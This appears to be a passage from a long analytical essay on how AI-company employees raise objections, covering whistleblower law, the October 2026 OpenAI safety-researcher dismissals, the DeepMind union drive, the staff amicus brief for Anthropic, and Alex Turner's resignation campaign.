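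If a safety researcher reports such a danger to the attorney general and loses her job a month later, she must first show that the report probably contributed to her dismissal. The company must then prove, by a higher standard of evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway. This rule helps her because the company holds most of the records. But a product designer who made the same report could not use the rule, since assessing those risks isn't part of the designer's job. Other California law protects any employee who reports lawbreaking, but some who report a lawful danger remain unprotected.

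SB 53 offers even less to someone who objects to military contracts, because its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government, however many people might die. A safety researcher who feared that the Pentagon would use a model for lawful but indiscriminate killing would therefore struggle to rely on SB 53.

EU rules cover more people but fewer subjects. They can protect a contractor in Dublin who reports a breach of the AI Act, and sometimes a person who goes public, for example after the authorities have failed to act for three months. They do not protect a person who reports a lawful investment. British law is closer to what the "Right to Warn" signatories wanted, because it covers danger to health or safety even when nobody has broken a law or the danger is in another country. A DeepMind researcher in London could plausibly use it to report a dangerous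 military system, though proving a reasonable belief about classified work would be difficult.

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. The bill, which Congress has not passed, would extend protection nationwide to people outside safety teams, and companies could not make employees waive it by contract. It would protect someone who warned about a neglected danger, but not someone whose only complaint was that a ruler should not profit from AI.

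### What developers promise their own staff

Developers can promise more than the law requires. In October 2024, OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy, which sets out how employees can report problems, including anonymously, forbids retaliation, and confirms that they may go to government agencies. The same month, Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy to promise an anonymous channel for reporting breaches of that policy. It also promised that no non-disparagement clause would stop employees from raising safety concerns in public.

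Google's public code of conduct bans retaliation against people who report misconduct but was not written with AI in mind. xAI addressed the subject in one line of its 2025 risk framework, stating that employees are protected when they tell government agencies about imminent threats to public safety.

Anthropic's promise is the most useful to public critics, because it covers speech outside the company. But like the others, it mostly applies to safety, misconduct and legal breaches. An employee who objects to a lawful customer can usually ask a question at a staff meeting or sign a petition, but the company's tolerance of this depends largely on custom. Companies can also rewrite their policies, as Anthropic did when it dropped its pledge to halt dangerous development.

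### Why employers set limits

Employers have good reasons to restrict what staff disclose. A frontier developer's most valuable secrets may fit in a short message, such as a training method that makes a model much cheaper to build. A rival could copy the method without paying for the research. Leaks can also cause harm beyond the company. Publishing an unfixed weakness in a model's safeguards could help criminals exploit it, and staff with access to a model's weights (the numerical settings that make it work) could enable a foreign government to steal the whole system.

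If managers expect colleagues to forward their emails, they will put less in writing and invite fewer people to meetings, so safety staff may hear about problems later than they otherwise would.

These reasons support limits on information much more than limits on opinion. An employee who writes that OpenAI should not take money from Abu Dhabi reveals no secret, since the company has announced the investment. For harder cases, Bommasani and colleagues suggest that information competitors already have can usually become public with little harm, while developers can give more sensitive material to a government that keeps it secure. Specific security flaws should go first to the people who can fix them. A developer that applied these distinctions could protect its methods and still let staff say a good deal.

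### The dismissals at OpenAI in October 2026

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, around the start of October 2026. Their case concerns how they handled information, including contacts with outside safety groups, and does not involve fundraising, political donations or military sales.

Two of them had helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had asked METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to examine the incident, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. Balesni was also trying to get several developers to agree to keep their models monitorable, meaning people can detect misbehaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes out as it works. Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Wang also coined the term "pacing", which the "Pacing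 the Frontier" petition later adopted.

Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, traces the dispute from October 1, when the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers. OpenAI said then that the three had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures, and later told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026) quotes the company's public reply of October 9, which called the matter a "breach of trust" and said that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

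Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, gave their side on October 8 in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. Their individual cases differ:

- Korbak wrote on X that OpenAI told him, verbally and without details, that the reason was the way he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. The letter argues that the company was still writing the rules while the investigation went on, and that he tried to follow them as they stood.
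- Wang wrote that OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She had received access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, which it failed to do. According to the letter, messages from the two accounts appeared together, and when she opened a sensitive one by accident she told the executive within minutes.
- Balesni's work required long discussions with other companies. The letter maintains that he coordinated it with board members and senior executives, kept his managers informed, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. He believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety above its short-term corporate interests.

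They also denied giving The Information the material for a September article about a supposed new model design that would be harder to monitor. They said the leak had damaged their efforts to agree limits on such designs. Rumours had also circulated about a shared board-level memo, but they said nobody at OpenAI had raised this with them.

The main dispute is therefore whether the rules were clear and whether the three researchers broke them. Their account is more detailed than OpenAI's, which makes it easier to check but not necessarily true. OpenAI may have evidence that it can't publish without exposing the information it wants to protect. It could still show that evidence to the oversight bodies that received the letter, along with the written rules in force at the time of each alleged violation. Until someone independent has compared the evidence with the rules, outsiders have no good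 basis for concluding that OpenAI punished safety work or that the researchers deserved to lose their jobs.

The researchers asked OpenAI to keep its promise to place outside auditors inside the company, ensure its models remain monitorable, and state clearly how staff may work with external safety groups. They feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or restrict auditors' access.

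The first fear has not come true. On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with METR as well as Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The second fear has more support. In September, Altman had promised independent evaluators access like employees have. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the agreements and praises the choice of partners, but concludes that the agreements fall short of that promise.

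Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, but its agreement restricts how it can use what employees tell them. Apollo may publish this information only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The restriction protects OpenAI from rumours and honest mistakes, but it also lets the company keep the substance of a warning out of the published report when an employee is the only source for a serious problem.

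#### Why the case matters for other objectors

The rule OpenAI applied, on handling sensitive information, covers everyone, but an employee who objects to a contract usually needs to discuss its terms and may want advice from an outside lawyer or expert. If the boundary is unclear, a cautious person will say nothing, even about matters the company would have allowed them to discuss. Wang argued that the dismissals signalled to remaining staff that people who raised concerns could be next, "without being told why". Koch (2026), who helps AI whistleblowers, argued in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that the firings exposed the dangers of self-policing.

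SB 53 might not have protected Korbak even if his messages to METR had concerned a catastrophic risk. The law mainly covers warnings to government authorities and managers, and METR is neither. California lawmakers could extend it to cover warnings to approved evaluators. Without that change, staff will lack clear legal protection for speaking to the evaluators their employers invite in.

OpenAI also appears to tolerate some dissent. Its employees challenged executives over Leading the Future, and several funded a rival group, which company rules allow them to do in a personal capacity. Nothing public suggests that OpenAI punished them. California law forbids employers from controlling their employees' political activities, so these objectors had stronger legal protection than someone who shares an internal document.

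Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* relays Leopold Aschenbrenner's account of his dismissal from OpenAI in 2024. The main official reason was a memo he had shared with outside researchers six months earlier, after removing what he considered confidential. OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for AGI in 2027–2028. Aschenbrenner thought the underlying reason was that he had taken security concerns to the board. OpenAI has said those concerns did not lead to his departure.

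In another case, KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week* reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed a senior safety executive who opposed its plan to offer AI erotica. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague because of his sex, an allegation she called "absolutely false". An objection does not protect someone from dismissal for genuine misconduct, but it may still have contributed to a dismissal when the employer alleges misconduct. Three such disputes are a reason to want independent investigations, but they don't establish which side was right in any of them.

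### The SpaceX letter about Musk

The closest test of how the law treats employees who object to a leader began at SpaceX in June 2022, before the company owned an AI developer. Employees circulated an open letter in which they called Elon Musk's public behaviour "a frequent source of distraction and embarrassment". They asked SpaceX to distance itself from his personal brand, hold all leaders equally accountable and apply its rules on unacceptable behaviour consistently. Gwynne Shotwell, the company's president, told staff that colleagues had felt pressured to sign the letter, and objected to what she called "overreaching activism". SpaceX soon dismissed several of the people involved.

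Eight of them relied on the National Labor Relations Act, which protects employees who act together over their pay or working conditions. They had to connect Musk's behaviour to their own workplace, but did not have to prove that he had broken a law. They could make the connection because some of his posts joked about a sexual harassment allegation against him, and the letter complained about how SpaceX dealt with harassment. In January 2024 an official of the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which enforces the Act, accused SpaceX of dismissing them illegally.

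SpaceX sued the next day, arguing that the NLRB's structure was unconstitutional because the president could not freely remove its members and judges. In August 2025 a federal appeals court upheld an order that stopped the NLRB's case while SpaceX's lawsuit continued. The agency that oversees labour relations at airlines and railways then concluded that SpaceX was an air carrier covered by the law that agency administers. The NLRB dropped its case in February 2026 for lack of jurisdiction, and no judge decided whether the employees had a right to send the letter. Former employees also sued SpaceX and Musk in California in 2024 over alleged harassment and retaliation, and that lawsuit does not depend on the NLRB.

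The case offers AI staff some guidance but sets no precedent. Employees who write that a leader's conduct increases the risk of harassment at work have a better claim than those who object to the politician the leader supports. A petition about an investor would also support only a weaker claim, because it concerns working conditions indirectly, if at all. The Act also excludes supervisors, so many of the directors and vice-presidents who signed Google's Pentagon letter probably could not rely on it. Employees of xAI may first have to establish which labour law covers them, because SpaceX now owns the company.

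The form of a protest also matters, because a company can more easily justify punishing people for occupying an office than for signing a letter, whatever it thinks of their cause. In April 2024 Google dismissed 28 employees after sit-ins at its offices over Project Nimbus, and it dismissed more soon afterwards. The organisers counted about 50 dismissals in all. Google said the protesters had disrupted colleagues' work, while the organisers said that some of those dismissed had not taken part.

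### The union drive at Google DeepMind

DeepMind's London staff are trying to secure by agreement what the law does not give them. Nolan reported in May 2026 that they had asked Google to recognise two unions, the Communication Workers Union and Unite, a week after the Pentagon deal. They wanted Google to stop supplying AI to the US and Israeli militaries, and they made three demands about how it governs its work:

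- Google should restore the pledge on weapons and surveillance that it dropped in 2025.
- An independent body should oversee ethics.
- Each employee should have a right to refuse work on moral grounds.

The right to refuse turns a moral objection into a question about working conditions, where unions and labour law have the most influence. But it would not stop the project if other staff agreed to do the work. Google would also need a rule for general-purpose models, because improving Gemini for schools also improves it for the army. Restoring the pledge would affect far more people, but Google would give up contracts as well as managerial control.

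The wider campaign includes protests and "research strikes", in which staff would withhold work on core products such as Gemini. One researcher told Nolan that employees had always gained influence by making controversial projects too costly to continue. Strikes could do that, but British law protects strikers only if they follow strict procedures and the dispute is mainly about matters such as pay and conditions. A strike solely against a Pentagon contract would therefore be risky, though one over the right to refuse such work would be easier to defend.

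London staff have more job security than colleagues in California. Employees with two years' service can challenge an unfair dismissal, so Google needs a lawful reason to dismiss them. It may not dismiss anyone for joining a union.

In May Google replied that no vote to unionise had taken place and that it valued constructive dialogue with employees. By early December a ballot was still to come, and Google had not recognised either union or publicly accepted any of the three demands. Recognition alone would not oblige it to bargain over the demands.

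## How colleagues, rivals and professional bodies respond

The law protects few principled objections, so objectors depend heavily on how others in the field treat them. No professional code sets out how AI researchers should object, but the disputes of 2025 and 2026 suggest that colleagues expect five things of objectors.

| Expectation | Whom it protects | What it suppresses |
|---|---|---|
| Speak in a personal capacity | The employer, and colleagues who disagree with the speaker | The weight that an official position would carry |
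| Keep confidences | Colleagues who spoke freely in private | Evidence that outsiders need to check the objector's story |
| Try inside the company first | Managers, who get a chance to change course | Public warnings while a decision is still open |
| Show a cost | The audience, from cheap or self-serving protest | People who can't afford to lose their job |
| Do not guess at motives | People whose reasons outsiders cannot see | Fair questions about money and conflicts of interest |

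### Letters from rival companies' staff

In the week of the Pentagon's February 2026 deadline for Anthropic, employees of Google and OpenAI published a joint letter, "We Will Not Be Divided". Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* reports that they urged their executives to put aside their differences "and stand together" against the Pentagon's demands. According to Nolan's *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (2026), the letter had nearly 900 signatures by March 10. The signatories asked both companies to refuse the two uses that Anthropic had refused.

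The signatories argued that the Pentagon could play the companies off against each other because each feared that its rival would give in, a version of the prisoner's dilemma. A public letter shows each company that its rival's staff want to hold out. But staff can't commit their executives to holding out, and OpenAI made its own deal on the day of the deadline.

Another letter that week told the leaders of Google, Microsoft and Amazon to reject the Pentagon's advances and disclose their contracts with "other repressive state agencies", including Immigration and Customs Enforcement. It asked for much more, and anyone who opposed autonomous weapons but supported deportations would have had trouble signing it. A narrow letter can attract a wider range of people, but it may leave out what many of them care about most. Alex Turner's petition to Jeff Dean had this problem. A footnote reported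 by the New York Times said that many signatories opposed warrantless surveillance of anyone in the world, but had left this out of their request to improve its chances.

### The brief supporting Anthropic

Anthropic sued the government on March 9, and employees of its two main rivals, Google and OpenAI, filed an amicus brief supporting it the same day. The brief had 37 signatories, according to Gizmodo's *Google and OpenAI Just Filed a Legal Brief in Support of Anthropic*. Turner (2026) says in *Why I left Google DeepMind*, a longer version of his resignation essay, that 18 of them worked at Google and that he recruited eight of those, including Dean.

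Protect Democracy, the nonprofit that filed the brief, explains its argument in *Safeguarding frontier AI labs’ guardrails from government overreach* (2026). The signatories wrote that even the best current systems "cannot safely or reliably handle fully autonomous lethal targeting", and that AI should not be available for mass surveillance of Americans. They accepted that such limits could be set in various ways but insisted that the limits "must be in place". They also warned that punishing a leading American developer would damage the country's competitiveness and discourage public debate about AI's risks.

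The signatories acted in a personal capacity and asked nothing of their own employers. An OpenAI researcher could therefore defend Anthropic's right to refuse the Pentagon's terms without saying that OpenAI had been wrong to sign a deal with it. For the same reason, Google did not have to endorse or disown its chief scientist's opinion while it was negotiating with the Pentagon.

Microsoft (2026) filed its own brief on March 10 in support of Anthropic's request for an emergency order, and TechNet (2026) announced a brief from four technology trade associations on March 16. Turner had sent Google's lawyers several memos suggesting that Google file a brief too. He argued that if the threat against Anthropic stood, the government could use it against Google in every later negotiation. Google filed nothing. *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (Wilczynski, Farrell and Hefter, 2026) reports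 that the case Anthropic won in California in August was still before the appeals court there in October.

Some Pentagon officials reportedly treated the staff's brief as a sign of what Google might do. In a New York Times article of March 18 that Turner reproduces, a former official said the signatures had added to worries about Google. Some officials feared the company would back out, as it had over Project Maven. Turner concludes the brief helped to slow the deal.

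That is plausible, but the only evidence for it is one anonymous former official's account, and Maven by itself gave the Pentagon a reason to hesitate. Google still signed its contract seven weeks after the brief. The officials' worry could even have worked against the objectors, since a buyer who expects a supplier to change its mind has a reason to demand a clause denying the supplier any veto. Google's contract has such a clause, though no public evidence connects the clause to the brief.

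Dean's signature and Greg Brockman's donations were both made in a personal capacity, but outsiders read them as evidence about the men's companies. A junior engineer's signature is more likely to be taken as personal, because few people would mistake the engineer's opinion for Google's.

### Dean's departure

Dean left Google in August 2026, after 27 years, to found Discovery Loop with several Google colleagues. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) describes it as an independent public benefit corporation in which Google will invest. Sundar Pichai said Dean was leaving on good terms, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google reveals big shakeup in its AI teams as Jeff Dean leaves* (2026). Google announced Hassabis's move to chairman the same day, but a spokesperson told Axios that the two changes were unconnected (*Google's AI leadership shuffle*, 2026).

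In a WIRED article that Turner quotes, Dean said Pichai had tried over several meetings to keep the group, which wanted the fun and freedom of a start-up. It is not publicly known whether the Pentagon contract also played a part.

Turner had criticised Dean for staying at Google after signing the 2018 pledge against lethal autonomous weapons. After Dean left, Turner added a note to his essay saying that the departure honoured the pledge, whatever Dean's reason. Turner is right that Dean no longer improves the models Google supplies to the Pentagon. But the departure achieved little as a protest, because Dean gave Google's managers no public reason to connect it with the contract, and they were investing in his company.

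### What Achiam could say about OpenAI

Joshua Achiam publicly criticised OpenAI over its subpoena of a critic while he was the company's head of mission alignment. In October 2025 Nathan Calvin, the top lawyer at the AI policy group Encode, wrote on X that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home with the subpoena. It demanded his private messages about SB 53, the California AI safety law that Encode had supported. OpenAI had obtained the subpoena through its lawsuit with Elon Musk, and Calvin accused the company of using the case to intimidate critics.

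Achiam replied on X that "this doesn't seem great", and said that he was writing at "possibly a risk to my whole career". He wrote that OpenAI must not become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one". Jason Kwon, OpenAI's strategy chief, responded that Encode had taken Musk's side in court and that the company wanted to know who was funding it. Encode denied that Musk was funding it.

Achiam kept his job. OpenAI dissolved his small team in February 2026 and made him its chief futurist, but nothing public connects that to what he posted. He disclosed no secret, because Calvin had already made public the matter he commented on. He also spoke only for himself and did not accuse any colleague of bad faith. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed a year later faced accusations about how they handled information. Current OpenAI employees therefore seem to have considerable freedom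 to express opinions but much less to share what they know.

That freedom is less useful if people don't believe they have it. Achiam was a senior employee whose job was to keep the company true to its mission, and he still thought a mild criticism might end his career. A new hire with the same opinion would probably have said nothing.

### Confidences and internal channels

Turner followed the rule about confidences strictly. He had avoided reporters during his campaign, partly to be fair to people like Dean. In his essay he quotes nobody's private words without permission. He tells readers that they can't verify his descriptions of private conversations and should "weight them accordingly", and says he had to cut material that would have supported his case because of the rule.

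The rule benefits both people like Dean and the employees who want to talk to them. An executive who expected to read about a lunch in the press would not agree to one with a research scientist he barely knew. But the rule also keeps readers from learning whether Dean ever threatened to resign, which is the most important question in Turner's story. They have to rely on Turner's inference that he did not, although Turner may know more than he has written.

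Raising an objection internally first has a similar drawback. It works badly when the company controls the timetable and keeps it secret. Turner spent weeks waiting for policy staff to assess his proposed safeguards, and Google signed before they answered. By the time he could publish the proposal, it was too late for outside experts or legislators to press Google to adopt it. Going to managers first does give them a chance to fix the problem, and it makes an objector more credible later, because nobody can say that Turner, for example, rushed to the press. Objectors could limit the risk by setting a date after which they will speak publicly about anything that isn't confidential.

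### The cancelled poll

Turner also sought help from a professional body, the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), founded in 2024 to be "a unified voice" for its field. It was meeting in Paris when the Pentagon's ultimatum became news. Stuart Russell, who chairs its steering committee, co-wrote the standard textbook on AI and had campaigned for over a decade against autonomous weapons.

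Turner says that Russell agreed over lunch on February 25 to make a statement, hold a vote of IASEAI's members, and approach the prominent AI scientists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. Turner had already asked Bengio, whose office declined without giving a reason.

Russell raised the matter on stage that afternoon. He called the Pentagon's behaviour an "extortion racket" and proposed asking members whether Anthropic should be free to refuse uses it had not agreed to. Turner asked what he would say to Google and OpenAI, and Russell replied that taking the same stand seemed to be "up to them". In a show of hands, almost everyone favoured supporting Anthropic. Mark Nitzberg, the interim executive director, announced that IASEAI would ask its members and directed everyone else to the membership desk, and Turner paid $75 to join.

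Nitzberg had told Turner that the poll would close the next night. If two-thirds of members agreed, Russell would sign a statement for IASEAI, and otherwise he would sign one for himself. The poll never opened, and neither statement appeared. Turner reports that Nitzberg gave him a changing list of reasons:

- IASEAI needed more time to write a statement.
- It did not know which principle to base one on.
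- Joining a news story about Anthropic and the Pentagon had "pros and cons".
- It wanted to improve its procedures for such situations first.
- Anthropic had now spoken for itself.

Lack of time was a good reason to miss a deadline two days away, but not to stay silent during the months the lawsuit lasted. The four trade associations filed their brief 19 days after the Paris meeting, even though they had to satisfy members who could lose government business. A young organisation may well need better procedures, but it could have explained this to the people who had joined to vote. The last reason is the weakest, because the poll was meant to show that people outside Anthropic supported the company.

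Turner writes that both IASEAI and Russell promised a poll. In the recording, Russell said only that IASEAI would try to hold one "if we have time". Nitzberg attached no such condition. The charge of a broken promise is therefore stronger against IASEAI than against Russell, unless Turner's account of the lunch is complete and Russell agreed to speak for himself in any event.

Turner also points out that in September 2025 Russell, Bengio and Hinton signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which named autonomous weapons and mass surveillance as uses to ban by international agreement. In the version of his essay that Transformer published, he accuses them of falling silent once defending a red line meant opposing a particular government. But the Call asks governments to make rules and doesn't commit its signatories to defend a company in a contract dispute. Turner's case is weakest against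 Hinton, whom he does not describe asking directly, and Bengio had promised Turner nothing. Neither Nitzberg nor any of the three scientists is known to have answered the essay in public.

#### The case for staying silent

A scientist can have good reasons not to join a dispute like this one. Bengio chairs an international report on AI safety meant for governments with very different politics, and he could lose some of their trust by attacking one of them. The Pentagon already suspected Anthropic of being a political opponent of the administration, and a statement from well-known campaigners might have strengthened that suspicion. Experts also can't comment on every event that touches on their subject, and if they had to, their silence on any one event would start to look like approval.

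Turner accepts some of this, and agrees that nobody owed him help merely because he asked. His best reply is that IASEAI also refused help that would have taken very little effort. For weeks he asked Nitzberg for private introductions to decision-makers at Google, or for Russell to contact them quietly, and his message of March 30 went unanswered. Concern about a public fight with the Trump administration doesn't explain refusing private help. But Russell could have approached Google without telling Turner, and a private approach that failed would have left no trace.

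### How AI safety forums received Turner's essay

Turner also posted the essay on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers discuss their work. Most commenters thanked or praised him. The post *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age* called his story a "cautionary tale", given the terms on which Hassabis had sold DeepMind. Admirers are more likely to comment on a resignation, so the response is weak evidence of what Turner's former colleagues thought.

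Some readers disagreed with Turner. One suggested that Google might do more good by agreeing to the Pentagon's terms and then cooperating badly, as Bulgaria's government did with some of Nazi Germany's demands. Turner replied that Google had agreed to adjust its safety filters on request, and that he saw nobody in its leadership who wanted to stall. Another reader thought Turner was too generous to Anthropic, which was also proud of its military work.

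A moderator hesitated to put the essay on the forum's front page, which affects how often the site recommends a post. The moderator saw the essay as both a detailed account of how an internal campaign failed and a "social move" to say that DeepMind had behaved badly and deserved social punishment. The moderator considered the second purpose legitimate but counted it slightly against the post, believing that the forum should mainly teach people to analyse things. The essay went on the front page anyway because it would still be useful in a few years.

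One user answered that leaving it off would have been an "outrage". The user then withdrew that word but still argued that readers would have found Turner's strategic and moral reasoning harder to follow if he had hidden his opinion of Google. This is a good objection to the moderator's distinction. A forum that discourages campaigning protects readers who come for analysis, but an honest first-hand account of something the writer thinks was wrong will nearly always contain an accusation.

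### Paying a price

Several of Turner's admirers mentioned what he had given up. He was unemployed and had declined an approach from OpenAI's safety team. One commenter called it an important life lesson to notice when people bear "zero cost for their signaling of moral principle". Another recalled offering, when Turner joined DeepMind, to "precommit" to considering him a "massive jerk" if his Google shares ever made him act selfishly.

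A sacrifice is good evidence that someone is sincere, but not that they are right. It is also easier for people with savings. An engineer whose visa depends on the employer, or who supports a family, may see the same problem as Turner but be unable to resign over it. One reader therefore hoped that a safety organisation would openly fund Turner's next project, so that people with less money could see that someone would help them if they left.

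If audiences believe only researchers who resign, they will undervalue testimony from those who stay. Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks supported much of Jacob Coxon's warning while working at Anthropic. Their statements were useful because they still knew the company from inside.

### Amodei's memo about OpenAI's staff

Dario Amodei broke the rule about motives in a message to Anthropic's staff on February 27, within hours of OpenAI's Pentagon deal. He wrote that OpenAI had accepted its terms mainly to placate its staff, while Anthropic really cared about preventing abuses. He called OpenAI's approach to the deal "safety theater" and Sam Altman's public statements "straight up lies", and described OpenAI's employees as "gullible" and some of its supporters as "Twitter morons". The Information, which obtained the 1,600-word memo, reported that it derailed Anthropic's talks with the Pentagon.

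The memo annoyed people who had taken Anthropic's side. Critics pointed out that many OpenAI employees had signed letters supporting Anthropic's red lines (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff ‘gullible’*). On March 5, Amodei apologised "for the tone" and said the memo did not reflect his "careful or considered views". Four days later, OpenAI employees signed the brief in Anthropic's defence.

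OpenAI's quick changes to its surveillance terms suggest that Amodei's complaint about the contract was at least partly sound. Outsiders could check that complaint by reading the clauses, but they could not tell whether OpenAI wanted to prevent abuses or only to calm its staff. Amodei also called those staff gullible, which insulted the people best placed to demand better terms.

Altman, in turn, said it was "bad for society" when companies abandon democratic norms because they dislike who is in power. He was apparently referring to Amodei, and so also attributing a political motive to him. Anthropic's stated reasons for its two limits, however, would apply under any president.

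A complete ban on discussing motives would protect companies from reasonable questions. Staff may fairly ask whether an executive who defends a contract owns shares that will rise because of it, since that is a question of fact. Amodei could have asked what OpenAI's leaders stood to gain from the deal without claiming to know why they signed it.
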